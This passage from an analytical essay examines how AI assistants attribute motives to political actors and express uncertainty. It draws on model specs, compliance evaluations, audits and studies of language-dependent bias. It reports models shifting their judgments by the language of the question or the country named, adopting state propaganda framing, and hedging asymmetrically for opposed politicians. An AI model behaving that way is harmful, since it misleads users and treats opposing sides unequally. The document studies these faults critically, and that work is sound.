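| DeepSeek Chat | 85.2 / 74.8 | 83.5 / 74.5 | 84.8 / 61.5 | 81.0 / 47.8 |

The scores measure approval, but the written reasons sometimes mentioned motives. DeepSeek wrote that Russian backing "may signal ulterior motives", while American or European backing made the same policy more credible. Its scores hardly distinguished between the four powers until it was also asked for reasons, and then it marked Russia down by 33 points. Asking for an explanation is therefore not a neutral way to study a model's judgment.

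Some of the difference may be justified, as Chupilkin accepts, because who supports a policy can affect how well it works. Claude Sonnet scored the customs platform only 1 point lower with Russian support than with American support, but scored the cyber system, where trust matters more, about 29 points lower. Gemini's scores are harder to defend, since it rated even the customs platform 48.5 points lower with Russian support. Each combination of policy and country had only ten runs, so these figures are rough.

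The language of the question is a clearer example of an irrelevant feature, because it is no evidence of what an actor wanted. Smirnov (2026), in *The Language You Ask In*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 a May 2019 statement in which Ukrainian civic groups set "red lines" for the newly elected President Zelensky. He asked the same questions in Russian and in Ukrainian. The two answers agreed on the facts, such as who had signed and when.

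In Russian, the model wrote that the groups wanted to preserve the influence of former elites and the NGO sector and to keep their access to the state. In Ukrainian, it described them as afraid that "peaceful populism could turn into capitulation". These attributions of motive would leave readers with very different impressions, although the answers overlap, since the Ukrainian one also listed the groups' own role in politics among their interests. Both motives could be real. An assistant that gave both, each with its own likelihood, would have served readers of either language better.

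Smirnov ran one conversation in each language with one model, so some of the difference could be ordinary variation between answers. He thinks the training data is the most likely cause, because Russian state media and outlets close to them produce much of the Russian-language text about Ukrainian civic groups.

The Kyiv Independent reported that DeepSeek, when asked in Russian, described the 2022 invasion as aimed at "protecting Donbas residents" and "denazifying Ukraine". An assistant can properly report these as the Kremlin's stated aims, but presenting them as its actual motives is a serious error. Even in Russian, DeepSeek adopted the Kremlin's terms in only 29% of its answers. *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026) tested six models on seven questions about the war and also reports that the answers depended on the language.

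Two further studies measured something close to motive attribution, though neither asked about motives. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested how far models supported factual claims over Russian disinformation. Lapa, a Ukrainian model, averaged only 50.5% support for the factual side when asked expert-style questions in Russian. *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025) had four models rate six world leaders from 1 to 5. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the other three models did, especially in simplified Chinese, but still rated Emmanuel Macron above him. A model that rates a leader poorly may well also attribute worse motives to that leader, much as Waytz and colleagues' participants did with their opponents.

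Li and colleagues found that, even within one language, models explained the same American deployment as preparation for war or as a bargaining tactic depending on how the question was worded.

### Ways to score a motive judgment

One approach is to turn a motive judgment into forecasts on which the rival motives disagree. If Northland massed its troops to win concessions, it should send them home soon after Southland makes some. Suppose the assistant gives withdrawal within 30 days of a concession an 80% chance if Northland wanted concessions and 30% if it didn't. An assistant that is 70% sure of the motive should then forecast withdrawal at

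0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65.

One that is only 30% sure should say 0.45. Over many such cases, Brier scores would show which assistant was closer.

The motive judgments differ by 40 points in this example but the forecasts differ by only 20, so the scoring needs many cases. It also tests both the motive judgment and the assumption about how someone with that motive would behave. In 1962, for example, American analysts had the Soviet motive largely right but still got the forecast wrong. If Southland never makes a concession, the forecasts can't be scored.

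Experiments can separate the desire to help one's own group from the desire to harm another. In *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, Weisel and Böhm (2015) let football fans and supporters of political parties pay to benefit their own side, either with or without harming the other. People were mostly reluctant to do harm, except when the groups were divided over morality. In a second version, participants chose whether to help the other side as well, and more hostile groups showed more "hate" by withholding help. Whether the researchers found hatred depended on which behaviour they counted as hatred, and anyone who bases forecasts on Northland's motives faces the same problem.

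Researchers could also record the assistant's judgment now and check it later against archives or testimony. The US Federal Reserve publishes minutes of its interest-rate meetings after three weeks, so a judgment about why it raised rates could soon be checked against some evidence. Cabinet records usually stay closed for decades, and by then the assistant will no longer be in use. Old cases with open archives are no substitute, because a model may have been trained on historians' conclusions about them. The records may still not give the true reasons, as O'Mahoney warned.

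Swapping the actor's name is a much faster test. A researcher describes the build-up twice, once with Northland's name and once with another country's, and checks whether the assistant gives the same motive with the same likelihood. The researcher doesn't need to know the true motive, but the test can't show whether the assistant's answer is correct, because an assistant that explained every build-up as a bluff would also pass.

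The test can also penalise good reasoning. Suppose Northland has turned four of its last ten build-ups into invasions, and Eastland one of ten. The starting odds of invasion are 2 to 3 for Northland and 1 to 9 for Eastland. If field hospitals are six times as probable when an invasion is coming as when it is not, the same hospitals should lead the assistant to 80% for Northland and 40% for Eastland. A researcher can avoid this problem by inventing countries and giving both the same history, but then the test doesn't measure the effect of what the model has learned about real countries. Changing the language of the question while keeping the country the same also avoids the problem, since Northland's record is the same in every language, provided the translations are equivalent.

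## What developers instruct and how deployed assistants behave

What an assistant tells a user about Northland depends partly on its developer's written instructions. Developers around the world have begun to publish these instructions in documents often called model specs. In *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) found little independent guidance on how to write one, so each company's rules on uncertainty presumably reflect its own judgment.

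### OpenAI's rules on uncertainty

The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec contains a guideline headed "Express uncertainty" (OpenAI, 2025). The company has revised the document at least three times since, so the wording below is a year old and may no longer be in force.

In that version, OpenAI told its models to mention uncertainty whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does. The models were to be more explicit the less sure they were and the more harm a wrong answer could do. Someone deciding whether to leave a Southland border town would need a clearer warning than a student writing an essay about the build-up.

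OpenAI listed several causes of uncertainty, two of which roughly correspond to motives and forecasts. Some questions have no definitive answer, for example because the information is private, and others involve "predictions of future states". OpenAI did not suggest different wording for the two. By default, models were to express all uncertainty in conversational language and to give percentages or confidence intervals only if the user or developer explicitly asked for them.

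OpenAI's sample phrases for a model with no leading guess include "I don't know" and "I'm not sure". For a model whose leading guess has a decent chance of being wrong, they include "I think", "I believe" and "It might be". These last three phrases span a wide range of probabilities. Kent's colleagues used "we believe" for "probable", but a typical reader takes "might" to mean less than an even chance. Directive 203 requires American intelligence analysts to choose among seven levels of probability. A model that kept to OpenAI's sample phrases could tell a user that it had a best guess, but not whether it was 55% or 85% sure of it.

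OpenAI was more relaxed about numbers for quantities than for probabilities. If a user asked how many species of large animal died out in the last ice age, a model could answer "100–150", though not "127". So an assistant could freely write that Northland has 80,000 to 100,000 troops at the border, but not that the chance of an invasion is 25–40%. It is less clear whether the question "How likely is an invasion?" counted as an explicit request for a percentage or whether "unlikely" would have been enough. Quoting a prediction market price would probably have been acceptable, since it measures the traders' uncertainty rather than the model's.

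### The ranking of right and wrong answers

OpenAI also ranked the possible results of answering a question, from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

It added that models should not take this as a reason to hide their uncertainty, and that they should use reasoning and tools, such as web search, to reduce it.

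OpenAI's ranking orders the five results but doesn't set how much better each is than the next, so it doesn't determine how sure a model must be to answer without hedging. Suppose a developer scores the results 2, 1, 0, −1 and −3. An answer with a probability *p* of being right has an expected score of 5*p* − 3 if the model states it confidently and 2*p* − 1 if it hedges. Hedging then scores better than not answering when *p* is above 50%, and confidence scores better than hedging above 67%. If a confident error scores −9 instead of −3, which also fits the ranking, the model should keep hedging up to 89%.

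A bigger problem for political questions is that the ranking assumes every answer is right or wrong. That works for OpenAI's examples, such as a hash, which is a fixed string of characters that a program computes from a piece of text. OpenAI counted a wrong hash as a violation even when the assistant wrote "I believe" before it, and as a worse violation when it didn't. But a forecast that gives an invasion a 34% chance fits none of the ranking's five results, and people may never find out whether a judgment about motive was right.

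### Why does Acme want to buy XYZ?

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks why Acme Company wants to acquire XYZ Corporation. OpenAI classed this as information that is hard to verify. In the approved answer, the model gives reasons that have appeared in reports, then others that Acme "might also" have, and notes that neither company has officially confirmed anything.

OpenAI rejected two other answers. In one, the model states as fact why Acme wants to acquire XYZ. In the other, it writes that it isn't really sure, that "it's hard to say", and that everything is speculation because Acme never officially gave a reason. OpenAI marked this empty answer as a conflict with the "chain of command", its rules on whose instructions a model must follow. It gave the same label to an answer in which the model called a maths problem "too hard for me". The fault in both cases seems to be that the model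 didn't do what the user asked.

Most of the approved answer would work for Northland. An assistant could write that, according to news reports, the government wants to keep Southland out of the alliance, and add that it might also want to look strong before an election. This separates what reporters have found from what the assistant has inferred, and allows for several motives at once. The remark about official confirmation would need changing, because Northland has officially called the deployment an exercise. The assistant should present that as the government's claim, because an official statement doesn't settle the question, just as one from Acme would not have.

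The approved answer also doesn't indicate how likely any of the reasons is. If the assistant thinks there is an 80% chance that Northland wants concessions and a 20% chance that it wants to impress voters, a user who sees both reasons presented this way could easily assume they are equally likely. A model could add "the first seems much more likely" without breaking the rule against percentages, but OpenAI's example doesn't include such a statement.

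In another example, a user who cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. The approved model replies that it can't predict how she will respond, and offers to talk about rebuilding trust. OpenAI included the example to warn against white lies, and the rejected answer was a comforting "I'm sure she'll forgive you". But the approved model declines to forecast, while the model in the Acme example must at least set out some possibilities. The difference is defensible if it reflects the available evidence, since reporters have written about Acme's plans and the model has almost no information about the girlfriend. An assistant that treated every decision by another person as unpredictable could not help someone asking about Northland.

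An assistant may also state a motive when asked about something else. For example, it may answer a question about how many troops are at the border by writing that Northland has sent 90,000 "to intimidate Southland". In a separate rule on accuracy, OpenAI told its models to leave out a detail they were unsure of if the answer didn't need it. Here a model should leave out the motive.

OpenAI's rule against flattery also bears on judgments about motives. It required the factual part of an answer to stay the same however the user phrased the question. The models that Li and colleagues tested on the Iran war would have had difficulty meeting this requirement.

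### The versions of 2026

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company clarified on 18 August 2026 how its models should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters because questions about motive often take something for granted. A user who asks "Why has Northland decided to invade?" assumes a decision that the president may not have made, and an assistant that lists plausible reasons accepts that assumption. The approved Acme answer already partly avoided this problem. The user wrote that Acme "wants" to acquire XYZ, and the model replied only that Acme had reportedly "expressed interest".

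A much larger revision followed on 29 October. OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the guidance around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. This value includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), so the general duty to admit uncertainty still stands. The default against percentages is less certain to have survived, because it is partly a rule about style and OpenAI dropped most of its style rules in this revision, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. The October 2025 text is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI now tells its models about numbers, or about Acme.

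A complete reversal seems unlikely, though. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The older Acme example has a milder form of this fault, since few people would defend either of the rejected answers. The hard part is deciding how strongly to favour one motive over another.

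In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the new version, OpenAI tells its model not to treat a prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. The same rule would suit foreign governments just as well. An assistant that thinks Northland's president will probably order an invasion should not write that he intends to, because he may still be undecided.

### Claude's constitution

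Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on rules of action. Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence and reasoning. It also discourages deliberate vagueness, although Claude may openly decline to answer.

Claude still has to choose how to word a calibrated judgment. If it puts the chance of an invasion at 34%, it could honestly write either "about one in three" or "unlikely", but most readers would take "unlikely" to mean a lower chance.

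Anthropic compares Claude's role on political subjects to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and not volunteer its own opinions on divisive issues. This reticence applies mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because of differing values or ambiguous evidence. Where the evidence is clear, Anthropic wants Claude to say so plainly and avoid false balance.

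These instructions are hard to apply to a politician's motives. Whether Northland's president massed troops to win votes is a question of fact, but evidence about motives is usually ambiguous, and his supporters and opponents will answer differently. Suppose the evidence makes the election motive 80% probable. If Claude only gives the president's denial and his opponents' accusation equal space, its answer is balanced, but a reader may well conclude that the odds are even. To convey its actual belief, Claude would have to add that the accusation is probably true, which some of the president's supporters would take as a political opinion. Anthropic's warning against false balance seems to support adding it. The instruction to use neutral terms is easier to follow, because Claude can describe the same motive as "to win votes" rather than "out of cynical self-interest".

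### OpenAI's test of its own models

OpenAI acknowledged in its 2025 text that its models did not yet fully follow the Spec, and Constantin reports that it said the same about the October 2026 version. The company has also tried to measure the shortfall. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 25 March 2026) gives results for 596 short conversations that tested 225 specific points in the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer counted as compliant if its median grade was 6 or 7.

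| Model | Compliant answers | In ChatGPT when the results came out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% | no |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% | yes |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% | no |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% | no |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% | yes |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% | yes |

OpenAI had already removed the best model from ChatGPT by then and has since released newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Small differences in the table mean little. The two-point gap between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking is about 12 answers, and the grader was one of the models under test. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they didn't weight the prompts by importance or by how often such requests occur in practice. The prompts were also mostly simple and everyday.

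Guo and Wolfe report that newer models did better on honesty and transparency, the part of the Spec that contained the uncertainty guideline, but they give no separate rate for uncertainty. Such a rate would be very rough anyway, because the test averages fewer than three prompts for each point in the Spec.

A high compliance rate would also show only that a model followed OpenAI's Model Spec. The grader worked from the Spec, so under the 2025 rules it should have marked a model down for giving "34%" without being asked, even if the number was well calibrated. A model that wrote "it might invade" could pass regardless of the probability it assigned to an invasion.

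Between revisions of the Spec, OpenAI also adjusts how its models hedge. In March 2026 it announced that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant had reduced both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing", but it gave no figures for how common either had been. The two rejected answers about Acme have much the same faults, and OpenAI evidently thought its model still had both before the update.

### Full Fact's audit

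For its October 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading AI models every day for ten weeks. Its staff then annotated by hand several chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. One of their five criteria, transparency, covered whether a chatbot communicated uncertainty and distinguished fact from opinion. Another was whether it gave materially the same answer each time.

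Many answers were accurate and reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods about the more sensitive subjects. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several described rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it. They did not consistently attribute claims to sources. In a handful of cases they gave inconsistent answers, and one model stopped answering coherently.

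Some of these errors are a kind of overconfidence that no probability word would fix. If a rule applies only in England, an assistant that writes "this is probably the rule in the UK" still misleads people in Scotland. It should have said "in England". Similarly, a claim about motives may need to specify whose motives it describes. A claim about what "Northland" wants may be true of its president and false of half his cabinet, and adding "likely" doesn't tell the user which of them the assistant means.

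Full Fact's staff could also write a benchmark answer to each question, which would be much harder in an audit of motives. They can look up which documents a voter must show at a polling station. But if the question is why a government introduced voter ID, its ministers might say it was to prevent fraud, while its opponents might say it was for partisan advantage. Auditors could still check whether a chatbot had presented either explanation as established fact.

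Neither Guo and Wolfe nor Full Fact set out to count how often assistants attribute motives, or how often they state those motives as fact, hedge them or give a numerical likelihood. Smirnov's comparison of ChatGPT's answers in Russian and Ukrainian did look at motives, but it was far too small to estimate these frequencies.

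## Arguments for and against a standard scale in assistants

In its 2025 rules, OpenAI told its models to hedge in conversational language and to give percentages only on request. The main alternative is a fixed scale like the one American intelligence analysts use. A developer could apply the scale to every likelihood judgment, or use it only for outcome forecasts and express judgments about motives differently.

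### What a scale would add

Users can compare an assistant's likelihood judgments only if its words mean the same thing in every answer. Users also seldom notice when they have misread a word. Ho and colleagues point out that people tend to assume everyone else understands likelihood phrases as they do, so a user who takes "likely" to mean 90% has no reason to ask what the assistant meant.

The scale could have fewer than seven levels. According to Petridis and colleagues, people's readings of five expressions ("very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely") overlap enough across studies to support a standard scale. "About even" would be a safer middle term than "possible", because readers disagree so much about what "possible" means. A short scale loses information at the ends. A 1% chance and a 12% chance of a nuclear strike would both be "very unlikely", though a government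 might prepare for them differently.

A fixed range also lets people check the assistant's words later, though this helps much less with judgments about motives. Suppose an assistant calls 200 dated events "likely" over a year. If 130 of them happen, the rate is 65%, which is inside the American band of 55–80%. If only 90 happen, the developer knows the model uses the word too freely. Nobody could run this check on "might", which fits an event whether or not it happens. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2016), in *It Matters Whether Probabilities are Expressed in Numbers Versus Words*, add that many people later reinterpret their own vague estimates in ways that flatter their judgment.

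A scale would make it easier to test whether an assistant treats opposed parties alike. If the evidence that a left-wing minister acted to win votes is as good as the evidence that a right-wing minister did, the assistant should use the same likelihood word for both. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a related test with 50 pairs of opposed subjects, such as Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump. They gave each model 1,000 pairs of matching requests, for example to argue that each man is good. Among other signs of bias, they looked for a "differential hedge rate", which means hedging facts that are inconvenient for one side and stating the convenient ones flatly. They also looked for "asymmetric skepticism", which means demanding better evidence from one side than from the other.

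Phan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 grade the answers by comparing the rhetoric in each pair against a list of 38 techniques. A fixed scale would reduce part of that work to comparing two words. Models showed plenty of bias on this measure. GPT-5.5 itself scored 38.0% for balance, where higher is better, and Grok 4.1 Fast, the best of the leading models, scored 47.4%.

A scale wouldn't make a biased model fair. The model could still call one minister's motive "likely" and another's "unlikely" on the same evidence, though the difference would be easier to see. The bias could also move into the verbs, so that one minister "states" his reasons and the other "claims" them. A model can also look balanced by being vague about everybody, which is why Phan and colleagues scored helpfulness separately. When they gave Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness, its balance score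 rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

### Objections and replies

Readers rarely look up likelihood words in a table. Printing the range beside the word removes much of this problem, as the experiments with intelligence sentences showed. It also makes the choice of scale less important, because a reader who sees "likely (55–80%)" doesn't need to know whether the assistant follows American or British practice.

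A printed range creates a different problem, because readers may assume it came from a well-understood procedure. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, gives the example of AI researchers who say there is a 20% chance of AI killing everyone. Among themselves, they mean something like "unlikely but far from impossible". But the public sees them as experts, and most probabilities people hear, such as rain forecasts and surgery odds, do come from such a procedure, so listeners assume the 20% does too. Valentine compares this to a financial adviser who tells a client that a portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admits to guessing. The client would feel misled even if the guess was sincere.

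The risk may well be greater with an assistant, since people expect computers to calculate. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight American chatbot users about confidence percentages. Some took the figure as the probability that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from its source. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. The sample is too small to show how common each reading is, but none of these users had a manual explaining which was right.

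*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* takes the objection further, arguing that probabilities "carry no authority by themselves" and that a forecaster has to back them with similar past cases, a reliable theory or a good record. It finds none of these for human extinction, but accepts that track records have proved invaluable for geopolitical events. By this standard, an assistant can defend a percentage for whether a border crossing will happen, but not for an actor's motive.

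Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* replies that a probability states how likely something is, not how much anyone knows about it. Ordinary words work the same way. "No" is the right answer both to whether vaccines cause autism and to whether drinking monkey blood does, though only the answer about vaccines rests on many excellent studies. Anyone who wants to know the evidence behind an answer can ask. The essay is right about what a probability means, but Valentine's point is about what listeners infer, and a listener who wrongly assumes that a probability was calculated won't think to ask.

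Some evidence suggests that numbers don't make readers reckless. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser gave a fictional hostage-rescue scenario to 199 students in a college-level US military programme for officers and officials, with the odds stated either in words or in matching percentages. On a seven-point scale, support for the raid averaged 5.33 with words and 4.52 with percentages, while support for waiting for more information averaged 3.14 with words and 4.11 with percentages. If the percentages had seemed more rigorous than they were, readers should have been less willing to wait. However, these readers were judging a military operation, and they weren't asked where they thought the numbers came from.

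Valentine lists four ways around the problem and admits that each has a drawback. A speaker can explain that no good model exists before giving the number, but people who quote the number will drop the explanation. Vague words such as "a small but serious chance" leave out the numerical estimate. A survey figure is accurate but isn't the speaker's own view, and declining to give odds conveys very little. For an assistant, the explanation is probably the best option, since it needs only a clause, such as "about 60%, which is a rough judgment from past build-ups and the field hospitals". People are more likely to keep the clause when they copy the answer if it is in the same sentence as the number.

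Motives raise a further difficulty, because an actor can have several at once and it may never become clear which they were. An assistant can avoid part of this difficulty by asking whether a motive contributed, instead of which motive was the real one. For example, "Would Northland have sent 90,000 troops if no election were coming?" has a yes-or-no answer in principle, even if the government also wanted concessions. Alternatively, the assistant can leave out the odds and describe what the actor would be expected to do under each motive, which the user can check.

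An assistant could also report the evidence for and against a claim separately. Lohn's *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The evidence for rolling a star, called Belief, is 1/6. Two sides rule a star out, so its Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between them is ignorance. If an assistant found 30% support for the election motive and 10% against it, Belief would be 30% and Plausibility 90%, and the gap would reflect how little anyone outside the cabinet knows. But untrained readers would probably take "30%" as the chance that the motive is real. An assistant could convey the same thing in words: "There is some evidence that the election mattered and little against it, but most of what would settle the question is secret."

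Precise odds are most dangerous when they concern a named person's bad motive. Suppose an assistant tells users there is a 70% chance that a particular minister approved a contract because of a bribe. Even if the assistant is perfectly calibrated, 300 of every 1,000 people it describes this way will be innocent. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) warns about inaccurate and damaging information about a person that social media may amplify, and a percentage beside a name is easy to share. Replacing "70%" with "possibly" doesn't help much, because a vague accusation can do the same harm. It is better for the assistant to begin with the minister's stated reasons and the evidence for and against them, and to leave out odds that the evidence doesn't support.

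Finally, official vocabulary sounds odd in conversation. Few people want to read that a friend is "likely (55–80%)" to enjoy a film. A sensible limit may be OpenAI's rule of thumb that a model should mention uncertainty when that uncertainty would or should affect what the user does. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users, Warren and colleagues found that 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health, compared with 42% for role-play and entertainment. However, an assistant often can't tell whether a question is idle.

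### How an assistant differs from an intelligence agency

Intelligence agencies write for a small number of officials who see the same format every day and can learn its conventions. An assistant's users have no training or shared manual, and some may see a printed range only once. But they have the advantage of being able to ask what "likely" means and get an immediate answer. With a large model, that answer should usually be close to the probability the word was meant to convey, though several small models convert between words and numbers too erratically for the answer to be much use.

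Language is a bigger obstacle to a standard scale. Ho and colleagues recommend fitting a scale to its particular readers, so a developer would have to find suitable words in every language the assistant uses and test them on speakers. Percentages don't need translating, which is a good reason to print them. But a common scale can't make the underlying judgments agree. An assistant could use "likely" for the same range of probabilities in Russian and Ukrainian and still apply it to different motives. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a provider serving many language communities through one branded system may have different commercial and political incentives in each. It suggests this, along with training data, as a possible reason why political answers vary by language.

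The number of readers matters too. An analyst who habitually overstates probabilities by ten points misleads a few officials, who also hear from other analysts. If a widely used assistant has the same habit, everyone who consults it gets the same error, and comparing answers won't reveal it. Phan and colleagues point out that small biases compound across millions of readers. On the other hand, while Kent could not persuade his colleagues to give up their favourite synonyms, a developer can test a model's use of "likely" on thousands of questions and correct it for everyone in one update.

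### Four answers about Northland

When the assistant compared a planned invasion with a bluff, the field hospitals raised the chance of a planned invasion to 60%. It could tell the user so in at least four ways. The simplest is an everyday hedge:

> Northland might be planning to invade, but it could also be bluffing.

This wording is easy to read and doesn't suggest a calculation. But the typical reader in Kucharski's quiz put "might happen" at 40%, so many users would conclude that a bluff is the better explanation, when the assistant believes the opposite. A more careful everyday phrase, such as "somewhat likely", would help. It averages 59% in a table of human readings that Duan and colleagues compiled from earlier studies, which is almost exactly the probability the assistant wants to convey.

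The second answer uses a word from the American scale:

> It is likely that Northland is planning an invasion.

When the assistant writes "likely", the user learns which explanation it favours, and a developer can compare the word with those in other answers. But the average reader will take "likely" to mean about 73%, which is somewhat higher than the assistant's estimate. If new evidence raised that estimate from 60% to 75%, which is still within the band for "likely", the assistant would use the same word, and the user would not learn that the danger had grown. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser criticise verbal scales for this, because the best geopolitical forecasters revise their estimates often and in small steps.

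The third answer adds the range, and gives the analytic confidence in a separate sentence:

> Northland is likely (55–80%) planning an invasion and not bluffing. Confidence in this judgment is low because it rests mainly on reports of field hospitals and assumes the troops are not there for a real exercise.

The reader no longer has to guess what "likely" covers and can see what would undermine the judgment. The assumption about the exercise matters more than the choice of word, since allowing for a real exercise cut the chance of a planned invasion to 24% in the earlier calculation. However, the statement is longer, and some readers will mistake the range, which defines "likely", for a margin of error. Depending on how strongly the hospitals point to an invasion, the assistant's estimate could reasonably be anywhere from 43% to 75%, which extends below the printed range. An untrained reader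 may also take "low confidence" to mean that an invasion plan is improbable, so the reason after "because" is more useful than the confidence level.

The fourth answer sets out the rival motives and a forecast that would help to tell them apart:

> Northland may be massing troops to invade, or to frighten Southland into concessions. An invasion would probably require reservists, while a bluff probably would not. There is about a 50% chance that Northland will call them up by 15 April. If it does, an invasion plan becomes much more likely; otherwise, a bluff becomes the better explanation.

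The forecast is based on a 70% chance of a call-up if Northland is planning to invade and 20% if it is bluffing, so the overall chance is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50. A call-up would raise the probability of a planned invasion from 60% to 84%, and no call-up would lower it to 36%. The user learns what to watch for, and anyone can score the forecast after 15 April. But this is the longest answer, its two conditional figures are guesses, and it leaves out which motive is more probable today. The third answer would be more useful to someone who must decide tonight whether to leave a border town.

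None of the four tells the user whether Northland will actually invade, which needs its own forecast with its own date.

### The case for everyday hedges

The best argument for conversational hedges, with numbers on request, is that they suit the way people use assistants. Most questions about politicians' motives are probably casual, and plain language is enough for them. Dhami notes that people find words easier and more natural than numbers, and that words can also convey how unsure the speaker is of the estimate. A user who needs odds can get them within seconds by asking, and other users aren't shown a figure that they might mistake for the result of a calculation.

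Defenders of this default can also argue that models may not be able to use a scale reliably. Liu and Cohan found that whether a model hedged was informative, but which hedge it chose was much less so. A scale of seven words with official ranges would suggest distinctions that the model doesn't reliably make.

The benefits of showing confidence may also be small. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with different signs of confidence or sources, or with none. The signs slightly affected how people judged the chatbot at first, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct. With judgments about motives, the first impression may last because users seldom learn the truth.

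Some evidence supports a standard scale even though it seems to count against one. When Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser asked people to estimate probabilities, those who gave percentages had worse Brier scores than those who used words, by 13% among national security officials and 11% among members of the public. Using percentages made people more overconfident. But the people who used words chose from a fixed list of seven, so they were using a scale too. Scoring the answers by the current American probability bands also cut the gaps to 6% and 4%. The results may not apply to assistants either, since the subjects were people, and one of the models that Eikema and colleagues trained expressed its uncertainty about equally well in words and in numbers.

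The weakest part of the case is that it relies on users to ask. In Warren and colleagues' survey, requesting a confidence rating from the chatbot was among the least common ways of checking an answer. Most of those interviewed preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence", particularly for serious questions, so people may want ratings even if they rarely ask for them. A user who reads that Northland "might" invade and pictures a 40% chance doesn't know that anything is missing, so people misled by a vague answer are among the least likely to request a number. This is a strong argument against waiting for a request when someone may act on a forecast. It is weaker for motives, where the number would have much less support.
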